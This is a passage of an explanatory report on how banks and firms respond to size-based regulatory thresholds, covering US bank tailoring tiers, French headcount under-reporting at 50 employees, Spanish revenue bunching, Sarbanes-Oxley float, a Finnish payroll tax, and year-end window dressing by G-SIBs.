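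Revealed costs can also include items that don't appear in a bank's accounts. A higher capital requirement is costly for shareholders but does not add to expenses, and managers may dislike being examined. Alvero and colleagues compared spending on lawyers, data processing, auditing and similar items at banks above and below $10 billion, and found no significant increase after the act, so someone who looked only at the accounts would conclude that crossing the threshold cost nothing.

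The revealed cost may be too low, judging by First Midwest's figure. For a bank with $11 billion in assets, 0.41% of profit is about $700,000 a year, a tenth of what First Midwest expected to lose in debit fees alone. If crossing cost every bank $7 million a year, then in the model, banks that would otherwise choose to have up to about $13 billion in assets would stay below $10 billion, but the actual bunching was much weaker.

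First Midwest may have had an unusually large card business, and its figure assumed that it would do nothing to reduce the loss. But the model also assumes that a bank picks the size that earns the most now, which leaves out plans to grow. First Midwest expected to reach $15 billion within several years, and a bank with such plans will not stop for long at $9.9 billion even if crossing is expensive. The model also assumes that every bank responds to the threshold, whereas most of the Pakistani taxpayers just above a notch did not respond to one. Both assumptions push the estimate down, so it is probably best read as the cost that would explain the observed bunching if banks were free to choose their size and had no plans to grow.

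### One threshold removed, three added

After the 2018 law, regulators replaced the single tier above $50 billion with four categories. They finalised this framework, known as tailoring, in 2019, and it took effect in 2020.

| Category | Banks covered | Main duties added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| IV | $100 billion to $250 billion | Supervisors' stress test every two years; liquidity requirements |
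| III | $250 billion to $700 billion | Supervisors' stress test every year; the bank's own test every two years; a further leverage requirement; tighter liquidity rules |
| II | $700 billion or more | The bank's own stress test every year; stricter liquidity rules; capital must reflect unrealised gains and losses on certain securities |
| I | US G-SIBs | Capital surcharge and other requirements specific to G-SIBs |

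Regulators also consider other signs of risk, such as heavy short-term borrowing, but for most banks size decides the category.

The change allows a better test than the arrival of Dodd-Frank did, because one threshold disappeared while others appeared. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework*, compared quarterly bank sizes in 2016–2019 with those in 2020–2023. In the earlier period, about 75% of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion, and this share fell in the later period. Sizes between $80 billion and $120 billion had been fairly evenly spread, but in the later period they clustered at about $90 billion. Bunching below $250 billion also increased, though less.

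Banks also became more willing to cross $50 billion. Roughly twice as many grew past it in the later period, relative to the number of banks above $10 billion.

All of these changes are in the direction theory predicts. The difference between $100 billion and $250 billion is also consistent with the theory. Supervisors' stress tests and liquidity requirements begin at $100 billion and mostly get stricter at $250 billion. One new requirement at $250 billion is a capital buffer that regulators can switch on during a boom, but they have never done so.

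However, the number of banks is very small. Four banks grew past $100 billion before the change and five after it. Two grew past $250 billion before the change and four after it. Siedlarek and Wang conclude firmly from these counts only that the thresholds do not stop growth altogether. They did not analyse the $700 billion threshold because only six banks were near it. The cluster at $90 billion may also come from a few banks, since one bank that stayed there for four years would supply sixteen observations.

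Siedlarek and Wang also count 2018–2019 as part of the earlier period, although Alvero and colleagues estimate that the cost of crossing $50 billion had almost disappeared by then. If that estimate is right, Siedlarek and Wang's comparison of the two periods understates how much bunching the old threshold had caused.

Six regional banks were still just below $100 billion in assets in August 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). A March 2026 proposal would require banks between $100 billion and $700 billion to include most unrealised gains and losses on certain securities in their capital, as banks above $700 billion already do, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). If regulators adopt it, crossing $100 billion could become more expensive, so in theory more banks would bunch below that threshold.

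### Mergers, inflation and pandemic deposits

Mergers make all of these results harder to interpret. A bank may stay at $9.5 billion in assets while it spends a year negotiating a purchase, and in a size distribution it looks the same as a bank that has stopped growing. Marsh and Jacobs (2026), in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, found that some banks near an important Dodd-Frank threshold grew more slowly, while others grew faster over the long term, mostly by merging. An average of the two groups could show no effect even if the threshold changed how both behaved.

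The whole distribution of bank sizes is also shifting. Jenkins and Romanko (2026) report in *Banking Analytics* that from 2020 to 2025 the number of US banks fell by 13% and their average size rose by a third, to $5.8 billion. Researchers comparing periods several years apart therefore can't assume that only the rules changed.

Inflation accounts for much of the recent growth. Marsh and Jacobs found that individual banks grew mainly through mergers before the pandemic, and that inflation has played a greater role since. A bank can now cross a fixed threshold without lending any more in real terms. *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, a Risk.net article, reports that if the Federal Reserve had kept its 2019 thresholds in line with GDP, the $100 billion threshold would now be about $142 billion, and five banks would drop out of Category III.

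During the pandemic, households and businesses also deposited large amounts of government aid, so many banks grew without planning to. This could account for part of the increase in crossings at $50 billion. If the deposits were the whole explanation, crossings at $100 billion should have risen by a similar proportion, but they rose only from four to five. The new threshold may have discouraged some banks from crossing it, but with so few banks the difference could easily be chance. The deposits could also have carried several banks to around $90 billion at the same time, but they would not explain why banks stopped there.

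The FDIC has proposed raising its deposit-insurance threshold from $10 billion to $30 billion, which its staff expect would reclassify 76 institutions, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). The debit-fee cap and CFPB supervision would still begin at $10 billion, so the change may help researchers tell which rules lead banks to stay just below that size. If banks are mainly avoiding the fee cap and CFPB supervision, the bunching should barely change.

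These studies use quarter-end or year-end figures, so even a much larger sample would not distinguish banks that stayed small from banks that used window dressing, which means shrinking temporarily around the reporting date.

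## False reports and real changes at thresholds outside banking

The effect of bunching depends on whether firms stay small or only report that they do. A firm that stops hiring at 49 employees produces less than it could, while one that leaves workers off the form escapes the rule without producing less.

The most direct way to tell false reports from real changes is to compare the reported figure with a second source, such as payroll records. People miscount, so a few mismatches prove little. Deliberate misreporting is more likely if mismatches are more common exactly where they help firms avoid a rule.

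Researchers without a second figure can look at the inputs firms use. A factory that keeps its sales at €5.9 million by producing less needs less steel, electricity and labour, while a factory that hides €300,000 of sales needs as much as before. If reported sales bunch below a threshold but electricity use does not fall with them, the factories are probably hiding sales.

Hiding sales also raises a firm's reported ratio of materials to sales. If firms just below a threshold hide sales and firms just above it report honestly, the average ratio drops abruptly at the threshold. This test needs only ordinary company accounts. But firms just below the threshold may be a different kind of business from firms just above it, which would also make the ratio change abruptly.

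### The missing French firms

During the years these studies cover, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected body of staff representatives with its own budget), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these rules cost the economy. In 2000, far fewer manufacturers reported 50 employees than 49.

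In their model, better managers run larger firms, and each firm with more than 49 workers pays an extra cost for every worker, plus or minus a fixed sum. The estimate depends more on the firms above the threshold than on the spike at 49. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the number of firms falls along a nearly straight line as size increases, and above 50 employees the line resumes at a similar slope but lower down. A cost per worker lowers the whole upper part of the line because it makes every firm above the threshold smaller, whereas a fixed cost would mainly deter firms near the threshold.

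From the size of this drop, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Their estimate of the fixed sum was negative, at almost one worker's annual pay, so the total cost at exactly 50 workers was only about a fifth of one salary. These figures depend on an assumption about how quickly the benefit of an extra worker falls as a firm grows. With other values from the literature, the estimated tax ranged from 0.7% to 5.9%.

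Garicano and colleagues estimate that the loss in their model would be 1.3% of GDP if wages could fall freely. Almost all of that is the cost of complying, which they count as waste, and lost output accounts for only 0.02% of GDP. But France's high minimum wage and strong unions limit how far wages can fall. When the researchers assumed that wages fall by only 70% as much as they would in a free market, the estimated loss rose to 3.4% of GDP and about 140,000 jobs disappeared. Workers and large firms lose in this scenario, while small firms gain because they pay lower wages and don't have to follow the rules.

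Garicano and colleagues considered misreporting and doubted that it mattered much. Employers who lied to the authorities risked fines and prison, and in 2009 the state had 2,190 inspectors, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more workers. Workers are also harder to hide than revenue. Firms near the threshold invested more per worker, and their employees worked about 3.6% more hours than expected, which suggests that the firms were adjusting in other ways.

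### Two headcounts for the same firm

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, tested this by rebuilding each firm's headcount from payroll records, which employers file for every employee so that social security schemes can work out pensions and other benefits. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* that mistakes can bring heavy fines and that payroll software produces the files automatically. When the researchers averaged each firm's headcount on the last day of every quarter, which is how the tax form defines headcount, the spike at 49 disappeared.

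Between 2002 and 2015, only 10% to 20% of firms with 30 to 70 employees reported the same number of workers as their payroll records implied, although about half were within one worker. Many of these differences are probably honest mistakes, but the share of firms that reported too few workers rose from about 50% to about 70% around the threshold.

The size of the errors is even stronger evidence of false reporting. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, and so on, which brings the reported figure to 49 in each case. Even some firms more than 20 workers above the threshold did this. If noise in the payroll data were the explanation, firms that really had 49 employees would sometimes appear in that data to have 48, and there would be a matching peak in over-reporting by one, but Askenazy and colleagues found no such peak.

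Firms could safely report a false headcount to the tax authority because it generally didn't use the figure to calculate tax, and so didn't check it. Garicano and colleagues had in mind inspectors who looked for undeclared workers, but these firms had declared theirs to the social security system.

What a firm gained is less obvious, since the legal duty to set up a works council depended on a different figure, the number of full-time equivalents. But unions and most employees could not calculate that number, because they could not see the contract details it requires. They could look up the headcount from the tax return, because firms also file their accounts with the commercial courts, which publish them. In practice, the reported headcount became the figure that mattered. About 25% of single-site firms that reported just under 50 employees had a works council or had organised an election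 for one, compared with about 60% of those just above. This share did not jump at 50 full-time equivalents, the legal threshold.

Even a determined employee would have struggled to enforce the rule. In one case, workers sought a share of their firm's profits for 2005. Two auditors disagreed about whether the firm had 50.31 or 49.98 workers in November 2004, and they had similar disagreements about two other months. France's highest civil court settled the matter in 2017 in favour of the higher figures.

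### What remains of the estimated loss

Much of the evidence that firms near the threshold stopped growing disappears when employees are counted from payroll records. Garicano and colleagues had found that 12% of firms had exactly 49 employees two years in a row, compared with 4% at 47. Askenazy and colleagues found the same lack of growth in reported headcounts but not in payroll counts. By the payroll counts, firms that reported 49 employees grew about as much as firms of nearby sizes.

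Under-reporting could also explain some of the other adjustments. If a firm with 51 workers reports 49, its output and investment per worker look 4% higher even though nothing about the firm has changed. Garicano and colleagues had taken unusually high productivity just below 50 workers as a sign that good managers were keeping their firms under the threshold. The false headcount could also explain the extra hours per worker, if the researchers divided total hours by the number of workers on the tax return.

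The rules may still cost firms something. Garicano and colleagues also found fewer firms above 50 employees in payroll data than a straight line would predict. *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif*, a more recent study by Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) for the French government's policy institute, gives this some support. In tax returns for 2018, 1,213 firms had 49 employees and 537 had 50. Social security data showed no marked break, but there were slightly more firms with 30 to 50 workers than a straight line implied, and these firms grew slightly more slowly than others.

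Mikayelyan and colleagues call this effect modest. They found no sign that the firms were getting around the rules by creating subsidiaries, buying machines instead of hiring, or using trainees. They also acknowledge that something other than the threshold could bend the line. Blomquist and colleagues raised the same objection about bunching in general. It is harder to answer here because a slight excess spread over 20 sizes could have many causes, whereas a sudden drop at exactly 50 would point to the rule.

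The bigger problem with the 3.4% estimate is that it assumes every firm above the threshold obeys the rules. More than half of single-site firms with around 70 full-time equivalents had filed no report of a works council election. A firm that ignores a duty doesn't bear its full cost, so the model attributes compliance costs to many firms that were not complying.

Some of the cost is also a transfer from owners to employees. Firms that reported 50 or more employees earned about €1,100 less profit per worker than firms just below, or €55,000 for a firm of 50. That is many times the cost that Garicano and colleagues' model implies at that size, so owners do seem to lose money by crossing. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of the gap to works councils and profit sharing. The right figure is probably nearer €30,000, because they seem to overstate the council's budget. They put it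 at €29,000 a year, but it is set at 0.2% of payroll, which is €2,900 for 50 workers earning about €29,000 each. With either figure, a good part of the money goes to employees and is not lost to the economy as a whole.

The 3.4% is therefore best read as a high estimate, which would hold only with nearly full compliance and rather rigid wages. Askenazy and colleagues offer no alternative figure, and they doubt that one can be inferred from firms' behaviour alone, since a manager may avoid a works council because they don't want to share authority, even if the firm would lose little by having one.

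Misreporting need not undermine every estimate of this kind. India also has a group of labour laws that apply only to firms above a certain size. Amirapu and Gechter (2018, *Labor Regulations and the Cost of Corruption*) estimated from the distribution of firm sizes that these laws raise the cost of labour by 35%. They report that this result holds when they allow for misreporting by firms and by the officials who counted the workers.

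### Spanish sales below €6 million

In Spain, a revenue threshold determines how closely tax officials check a firm. Since 1995, firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue have come under the Large Taxpayers Unit, which has more auditors per firm, and more experienced ones, than the rest of the tax authority. Tax rates and paperwork are the same above and below the threshold. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) studied the accounts of firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007.

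Many more Spanish firms than expected reported revenue just below €6 million. Those that responded to the threshold lowered their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%. Over the same years, small firms paid a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower than large firms, but firms did not visibly bunch below the revenue limit for that lower rate. Many firms apparently cared more about avoiding the auditors than the higher rate.

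Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez had no second record of each firm's sales, so they used ratios. They worked out what would happen to average spending on materials and wages, each as a share of reported revenue, at the point where revenue passes €6 million:

| What firms just below the threshold are doing | Materials share above the threshold | Wage share above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Producing less | Higher | Higher |
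| Hiding sales | Lower | Lower |
| Hiding sales, overstating materials and understating wages | Lower | Higher |
| Actual data | Lower (78%, from almost 80%) | Higher (11%, from 10%) |

In their model, the firms that hold back production are more productive than the others below the threshold. They spend less on materials and wages per euro of sales, so they lower both spending shares just below the threshold. Firms that hide sales raise both shares, because they divide the same spending by a smaller reported revenue. These firms can save more tax by also overstating their materials, which lowers their value-added tax and corporate tax, and by paying some wages off the books, which lowers their payroll tax. Only the combination of all three kinds of misreporting fits the data.

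The test rules out a response that consists only of lower production, but not a mixture of lower production and false reporting. The shares could also jump in the same way without anyone lying, if the firms staying below €6 million were businesses such as wholesalers with thin margins. These wholesalers spend a lot on goods and little on wages, and they lose little profit by turning away a €300,000 order.

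Two other findings make this less likely. Taxable profit averaged 5% of revenue below the threshold and 6% above it, and stayed near those levels far from the threshold on both sides, whereas wholesalers clustering just below €6 million would distort the figures only there. The jump also appeared within each of five broad sectors. Evasion is probably the larger part of the response, although nobody knows how much larger.

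Firms responded most strongly in sectors where customers keep records of their purchases. In sectors such as metal manufacturing and transport, which sell mainly to other businesses, firms near the threshold reduced their reported revenue by €110,000 to €150,000 on average, counting firms that did not reduce it at all. Among shops, restaurants and hotels, the average was €60,000 to €70,000. Business customers record their purchases to claim tax back, so an auditor with enough time can find a sale that the seller did not report, whereas diners have no reason to keep their receipts. Restaurants may well evade as much tax as manufacturers, or more, but they could continue to do so above €6 million, so they had less to gain by staying below it.

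### American companies and their outside shareholders

A very different set of responses followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires an outside auditor to examine a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep its accounts accurate. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with a public float below $75 million, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. Public float is the market value of a company's shares, excluding those held by directors, executives and others who control it.

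*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that companies below the threshold invested less than comparison companies and paid out more cash to shareholders. These companies also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, announced more bad news and reported lower earnings.

These responses all reduce the float but otherwise have little in common. Cutting investment is a real change that may leave the company worse off. Paying out cash makes the company smaller, but the shareholders still have the money. If insiders buy shares from outsiders, the float falls but the business doesn't change. Bad news lowers the share price, and a company can choose when to announce it, which matters because companies measure their float on a single day each year. Lower earnings could reflect worse results or cautious accounting,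 and only cautious accounting would be a way of managing the figure.

Outright lying is difficult here because anyone can look up the share price, which is half of the calculation. The company has more freedom over the other half because it decides which shareholders count as insiders, and the legal definition leaves room for judgement.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found bunching below several thresholds based on public float, and inferred from it that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed American company 4.1% of its market value. As with the French estimate, this figure depends on how companies stay below the line. The same amount of bunching implies a lower regulatory cost if insiders can keep the company below the threshold cheaply by buying a few shares than if the company has to give up good investments.

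### Finnish firms that never grew

Finland used to charge employers a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher if their yearly depreciation exceeded €50,500. Depreciation is the amount a firm writes off as its buildings and equipment wear out, so it rises with the capital the firm owns. The threshold lasted from 1973 to 2009. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) studies its abolition with administrative records that link all Finnish firms to their employees and owners from 1996 to 2016.

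While it was in force, the threshold reduced the number of firms above it by about 18%. The reduction extended to firms with more than eight times the threshold amount, because a firm that holds back this year starts next year smaller. Bunching studies usually examine only firms much closer to the threshold.

Suppose 10% of small firms cross a threshold each year and 10% of large firms shrink back below it. In the long run, half of all firms will be large. If the threshold deters a fifth of the firms that would have crossed, only 8% of small firms cross each year, and the share of large firms settles at 8/18, or 44%. Very large firms become rarer too, because each of them had to cross the threshold first.

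Jysmä and colleagues used data from before the abolition to estimate the share of deterred firms and predict the distribution without the threshold. The prediction closely matched the actual distribution afterwards. They also estimate that the threshold had lowered employment, capital and value added by about 10% at the firms it affected. This looks like a real response, because merely reporting too little depreciation would not have reduced a firm's workforce. But some of the reduction must come from the higher tax on firms above the threshold, and would have occurred even if no firm had tried to stay below it.

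The 10% also depends heavily on a correction. The usual comparison of firms above and below the threshold, before and after the reform, shows almost no effect. Jysmä and colleagues argue that this comparison fails because the abolition let firms that had been deliberately staying below the threshold cross it. These firms were smaller than those already above it, so they lowered the average there and hid the growth. The correction uses the change in the share of firms above the threshold to estimate how many crossed because of the abolition. If that share was changing for other reasons, such as the financial crisis just before the reform, the estimate could be wrong.

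### Who checks the figure

Across the four countries, false reports were most common where they were easiest to get away with:

| Threshold | What limits false reporting | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| France, 50 employees | Almost nothing; officials don't check the headcount on tax returns | Under-reporting of staff |
| Spain, €6 million in revenue | Cross-checks with customers' records, but fewer auditors below the line | Probably mostly hidden sales |
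| United States, $75 million public float | The share price is public, though companies judge who is an insider | Less investment, cash payouts, fewer shares held by outsiders |
| Finland, €50,500 in depreciation | Reporting less depreciation usually means a higher taxable profit | Slower growth |

The Pakistani tax data fit the same pattern, since self-employed people, who report their own income, bunched much more than wage earners. But these countries differ in many other ways, and the researchers used different methods. A firm also needs a reason to misreport the unchecked figure. French employers gained from a false headcount only because unions and employees relied on it.

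Changes within France are more informative, because the threshold stayed the same while the information available to firms improved. Since 2018 the social security agencies have sent each employer an official headcount. In 2017, for every 100 firms that reported 48 or 49 employees on their tax returns, 38 reported 50 or 51. By 2022 that number was 52, according to Mikayelyan and colleagues, while the social security data still showed no marked break at 50. Firms appear to have started reporting more honestly without shrinking to match their earlier reports.

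The official headcount may not be the only cause. A 2019 law lets firms stay above the threshold for five years before most new duties begin, which gives them less reason to lie. But the number had already reached 45 in 2019, before the law took effect in 2020. Mikayelyan and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but suggest interviewing firms and their accountants to find it.

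## Year-end balance-sheet cuts by the largest banks

Regulators set the extra capital that global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) must hold mainly from figures for the last day of the financial year. A bank can therefore lower this surcharge by window dressing, which means temporarily reducing its measured size around that date, without filing a false report or giving up growth. Several teams of economists have measured how much G-SIBs do this, and some have tried to estimate how much of it the surcharge causes.

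### How regulators calculate the score

The Basel Committee's score measures a bank's share of the business of the world's largest banks. For each of 13 indicators, the committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of about 75 banks. The score is a weighted average of these shares, in hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 2% of the total on every indicator would score 200 points.

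| Category (20% each) | Indicators | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Last day of the year |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms; debts to them; securities issued | Last day of the year |
| Complexity | Notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives; hard-to-value assets; securities held for trading or sale | Last day of the year |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims; foreign liabilities | Last day of the year |
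| Substitutability | Assets held for clients; payments; underwriting; trading volume | Last day of the year for client assets, whole year for the rest |

Substitutability is how easily other firms could take over the bank's services. An over-the-counter derivative is a contract that two parties agree directly instead of trading on an exchange, and its notional amount is the sum from which they calculate their payments. If two banks swap fixed for variable interest on €100 million, that sum is the notional amount, although neither bank hands it over. Year-end figures account for about 87% of the score.

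A bank with 130 points or more is a G-SIB and must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The surcharge rises to 1.5% at 230 points, 2% at 330, 2.5% at 430 and 3.5% at 530. Each of these thresholds is a notch, so a bank with €500 billion in risk-weighted assets needs another €2.5 billion of capital if it moves from 229 points to 230.

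Because the score is a share of a total, it also depends on what other banks do. Suppose one bank holds €40 trillion of the sample's €600 trillion in derivatives, measured by notional amount. This indicator has a weight of 6.67%, so it adds 44 points to the bank's score. If only this bank cuts its derivatives by a fifth, the contribution falls to 36 points. If all the other banks cut theirs by a fifth and it doesn't, the contribution rises to 55. If every bank cuts by a fifth, all the scores stay the same.

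A bank with 222 points could cross the 230-point threshold just because its rivals had shrunk. Torstensson and Welz (2023) point out in *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework* that a bank expecting this may shrink at year-end just to keep its score unchanged.

American G-SIBs also calculate a second score, described in the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026). It replaces substitutability with the bank's reliance on short-term funding from financial markets, and it uses fixed multipliers instead of global totals. The bank must meet the higher of the two surcharges, usually the one from the second score. Because the multipliers are fixed, a bank can still lower its second score by cutting its own balance sheet, but cuts by its rivals don't affect that score.

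### How far scores fall in December

The Basel Committee calculates scores only once a year, so researchers must estimate them for the other quarters from the data banks send to their supervisors. *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2018) did this for 97 euro area banks from late 2014 to the end of 2017. In the last quarter of the year, scores fell by an average of 2.3 points at banks too small to report to the committee, 5.5 points at larger banks that had to report, and 13.9 points at the eight G-SIBs. Among the reporting banks, the fall was larger at those whose previous score was within 20 or 30 points of a threshold.

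Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, studied 166 banks in the European Union from late 2014 to early 2020. The G-SIBs' scores fell by 16 points on average between the third quarter and the fourth, and a few fell by more than 70. Garcia and colleagues compared each official year-end score with their own estimates for the quarters before and after, to see whether these falls had lowered any bank's surcharge. Ten banks had a lower surcharge in at least one year than their scores in the neighbouring quarters would have given them, and three others stayed off the G-SIB list in at least one year. The 13 banks together avoided about €31 billion in required capital. Six of them dipped below a threshold at every year-end from 2015 to 2019 and rose back above it afterwards.

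The number could be lower than 13. Of the three banks that stayed off the list, only one clearly dipped and came back. Another scored higher only before year-end and the third only after it, so they may have been shrinking or growing. The researchers also reached 13 by comparing official scores with estimated ones. When they used estimates for every quarter, the count fell to nine. It fell to five when they also assumed that global totals shrank by 15% at year-end, as would happen if banks outside the EU also made sharp cuts. Garcia and colleagues nevertheless consider their figures a likely lower bound. Banks also trim their balance sheets at the end of other quarters, so the G-SIBs may have been larger between quarter-ends than these estimates imply.

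It is harder to say why the banks made these cuts. G-SIBs have much higher scores, averaging 274 points in this sample against 16 for the other banks, so the same percentage cut lowers their scores by many more points. Torstensson and Welz estimated scores for 18 large euro area banks and found that the year-end distortion, relative to a bank's score, was about the same at G-SIBs and other banks. The larger drop in points at G-SIBs still affects which banks face the surcharge, because the thresholds are in points, but it is weak evidence that the surcharge causes the cuts.

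Differences among the G-SIBs are more informative. Those with the thinnest capital cut their scores by a further 22 to 27 points at year-end, according to Garcia and colleagues. European G-SIBs also faced a national surcharge, and during this period only the higher of the national and G-SIB surcharges applied. Banks whose national surcharge was at least as high had nothing to gain from a lower G-SIB score, and they seemed to cut less, although there were too few to be sure.

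### Derivatives at the American banks

*How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020) avoids the problem of scale by measuring percentage changes. It compares the eight American G-SIBs with 20 other large US banks from 2013 to 2019. In the fourth quarter, the notional amount of the G-SIBs' derivatives fell by 13.4% relative to the other banks'. None of the other 12 indicators changed by a statistically significant amount.

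When researchers test 13 indicators, there is roughly an even chance that at least one will look significant by accident. Berry and colleagues therefore also used records of interest-rate derivatives going back to 1996 to separate the seasonal pattern after the surcharge began in 2016 from any earlier one. They estimate that under the surcharge, the notional amount of the G-SIBs' swaps fell by about 10.4% in the fourth quarter relative to other banks, and that of their forwards by about 24.3%. Because this difference appeared in 2016, a long-standing year-end habit cannot explain it. Options showed no clear change.

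The banks probably achieved most of this through compression, in which they cancel contracts that offset each other and replace them with a smaller one. Suppose a bank holds a €100 million swap that gains value when interest rates rise and a €90 million swap, on otherwise identical terms, that loses value. Replacing both with a single €10 million swap would cut the bank's total notional amount by 95%, from €190 million to €10 million, without changing its exposure to interest rates.

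Banks probably lose less through compression than by turning away customers, which may be why American banks cut their derivatives and left the other indicators alone. European G-SIBs cut their derivatives too, along with their loans to other financial firms and deposits from them. The leverage ratio, a separate rule that limits how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital, may explain part of the difference. During these years, European banks could calculate it from quarter-end figures, while American banks had to use daily averages. A European bank that cut its lending to other banks on December 31 therefore improved both its leverage ratio and its G-SIB score.

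The comparison with other American banks also has a weakness, because the G-SIBs include the country's main derivatives dealers. Any change in the derivatives business around 2016, such as a new way of clearing trades, would affect them more than it would affect a regional lender.

*Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, a study by Pliszka and Schlam for the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, compared G-SIBs with other large international banks over eight years. The G-SIBs cut their exposures about twice as strongly as the other banks at year-end and rebuilt them about twice as strongly in the new year, which shows that the cuts were at least partly temporary. The pattern was most pronounced at G-SIBs close to a threshold or already subject to a high surcharge. According to the Bundesbank's *How the design of own funds requirements can influence banks' behaviour* (2024), the study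 covered total assets, debt securities, derivatives, hard-to-value assets and trading securities, so the behaviour was not confined to one product.

### Banks just below a threshold

The best evidence that the surcharge causes the cuts comes from *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024). It compares banks just below a threshold with banks that are above one or far away from it, rather than comparing G-SIBs with other banks. A bank with 225 points has a much stronger reason to keep its score from rising than a bank with 180 points, but holidays, taxes and customers' habits should affect both in the same way.

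Naylor and colleagues used confidential quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions. These banks held 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. Fifteen were no more than 40 points below a threshold in at least half of the years, and the other 55 formed the comparison group. For each bank, Naylor and colleagues added the fall in derivatives before year-end to the rebound afterwards, then divided the sum by the average level of derivatives in the quarters on either side. A bank that went from 100 to 90 and back to 100 would score 20%.

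By this measure, both groups dipped by about 5% at each year-end before 2016. Afterwards, the comparison group's dip stayed about the same, but the just-below group's grew to more than 20% in 2019, then eased to about 15%. After controlling for the banks' size, type of business, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues estimate that the surcharge added 8 percentage points to the dip at the just-below banks. Those banks held €351 trillion of derivatives in mid-2022, so the researchers put the effect at about €30 trillion a year, or roughly half of the total year-end fall. In a later summary, they put it at 3% to 5% of global activity.

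The €30 trillion looks somewhat high because it is based on reading the 8 points as a simple fall, when the measure counts each dip twice, once on the way down and once on the way up. Correcting for that would reduce the effect to about €14 trillion, or 2% of global activity. However, Naylor and colleagues also tried measures that count each dip only once, and these gave effects of 6 to 8 points, or €21 trillion to €28 trillion. The lower part of the published range is therefore easier to defend than the upper part. Double counting has less effect on the estimate that the surcharge explains about half of the fall, because it inflates both the whole dip and the surcharge's share of it.

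A more serious concern is that the researchers chose the 40-point range after looking at a chart of which banks cut the most, which makes a strong result more likely. With a range of 30 points below a threshold, the effect rises to 12 percentage points. With 25 points on either side, it drops to 4 and is no longer statistically significant, and with a range from 20 points below to 15 above, it disappears.

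Naylor and colleagues suggest that banks just above a threshold do not dip because supervisors can move them back up. The way the groups were formed may also contribute. A bank that is above a threshold for most of the year but dips below it every December has an official score just below the threshold, so it is counted in the just-below group. The banks left just above the threshold are those that did not dip, or did not dip far enough, and including them would weaken the result. This explanation fits the six European banks that dipped year after year, but it would be more convincing if the researchers had fixed the range in advance.

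The just-below group also contains many of the biggest dealers. Its banks hold an average of €19 trillion in derivatives, versus €4 trillion in the comparison group. Size does not seem to drive the result, since the effect was still 11 points when the researchers kept only banks with more than €800 billion in assets. When each year was tested separately, the difference between the groups was statistically significant only in 2017, 2018 and 2019. That may be because banks' positions relative to the thresholds change, and by 2021 only seven banks were actually just below one.

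### The industry's objection

The Financial Services Forum, which represents the eight American G-SIBs, disputes that its members window dress. It compared how the scores of G-SIBs and other US banks changed between the third and fourth quarters of each year from 2018 to 2023, and found that some scores rose and others fell in both groups. The Forum argues that falls at banks far too small to be G-SIBs must have ordinary causes, such as tax planning, year-end accounting and the renewal of customer contracts, because those banks have no surcharge to avoid. It says the same causes could explain the falls at its members.

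Year-end dips are much older than the surcharge. Garcia and colleagues note that regulators and newspapers accused American banks of window dressing after the Civil War, and that some economists attribute the dips to customers wanting to hold cash at year-end. Both groups in Naylor and colleagues' study already showed year-end dips before 2016, and the surcharge leaves about half of the later fall unexplained.

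But the Forum's comparison could easily miss the effect that other researchers found. It uses total scores, whereas American G-SIBs mainly cut one indicator. For a bank that gets a tenth of its score from derivatives, a 13.4% cut in derivatives lowers the total by 1.3%, which would be hard to see amid the score's usual variation. The Forum also asks why a bank that managed its score would ever let it rise at year-end. A bank in the middle of a range has no reason to prevent a rise, and a bank near a threshold may have stopped its score from rising further.

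The Forum also says that the earlier research did not consider other explanations. This is unfair to the two studies that compared banks' behaviour before and after 2016. Subtracting the earlier dip from the later one removes any seasonal pattern that stayed the same, and subtracting the change at comparison banks removes anything that affected all banks alike. A seasonal cause could explain what remains in Naylor and colleagues' results only if it began around 2016 and mainly affected banks just below a threshold, and neither tax planning nor contract renewals fit that description.

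As the Forum points out, this method cannot show what managers intended, but there is some direct evidence of their intent. Berry and colleagues cite reports that managers of US banks lowered their surcharges largely by compressing derivatives. One of these reports, a 2017 Risk.net article, is about JP Morgan urging its clients to compress their contracts because of the G-SIB rules.

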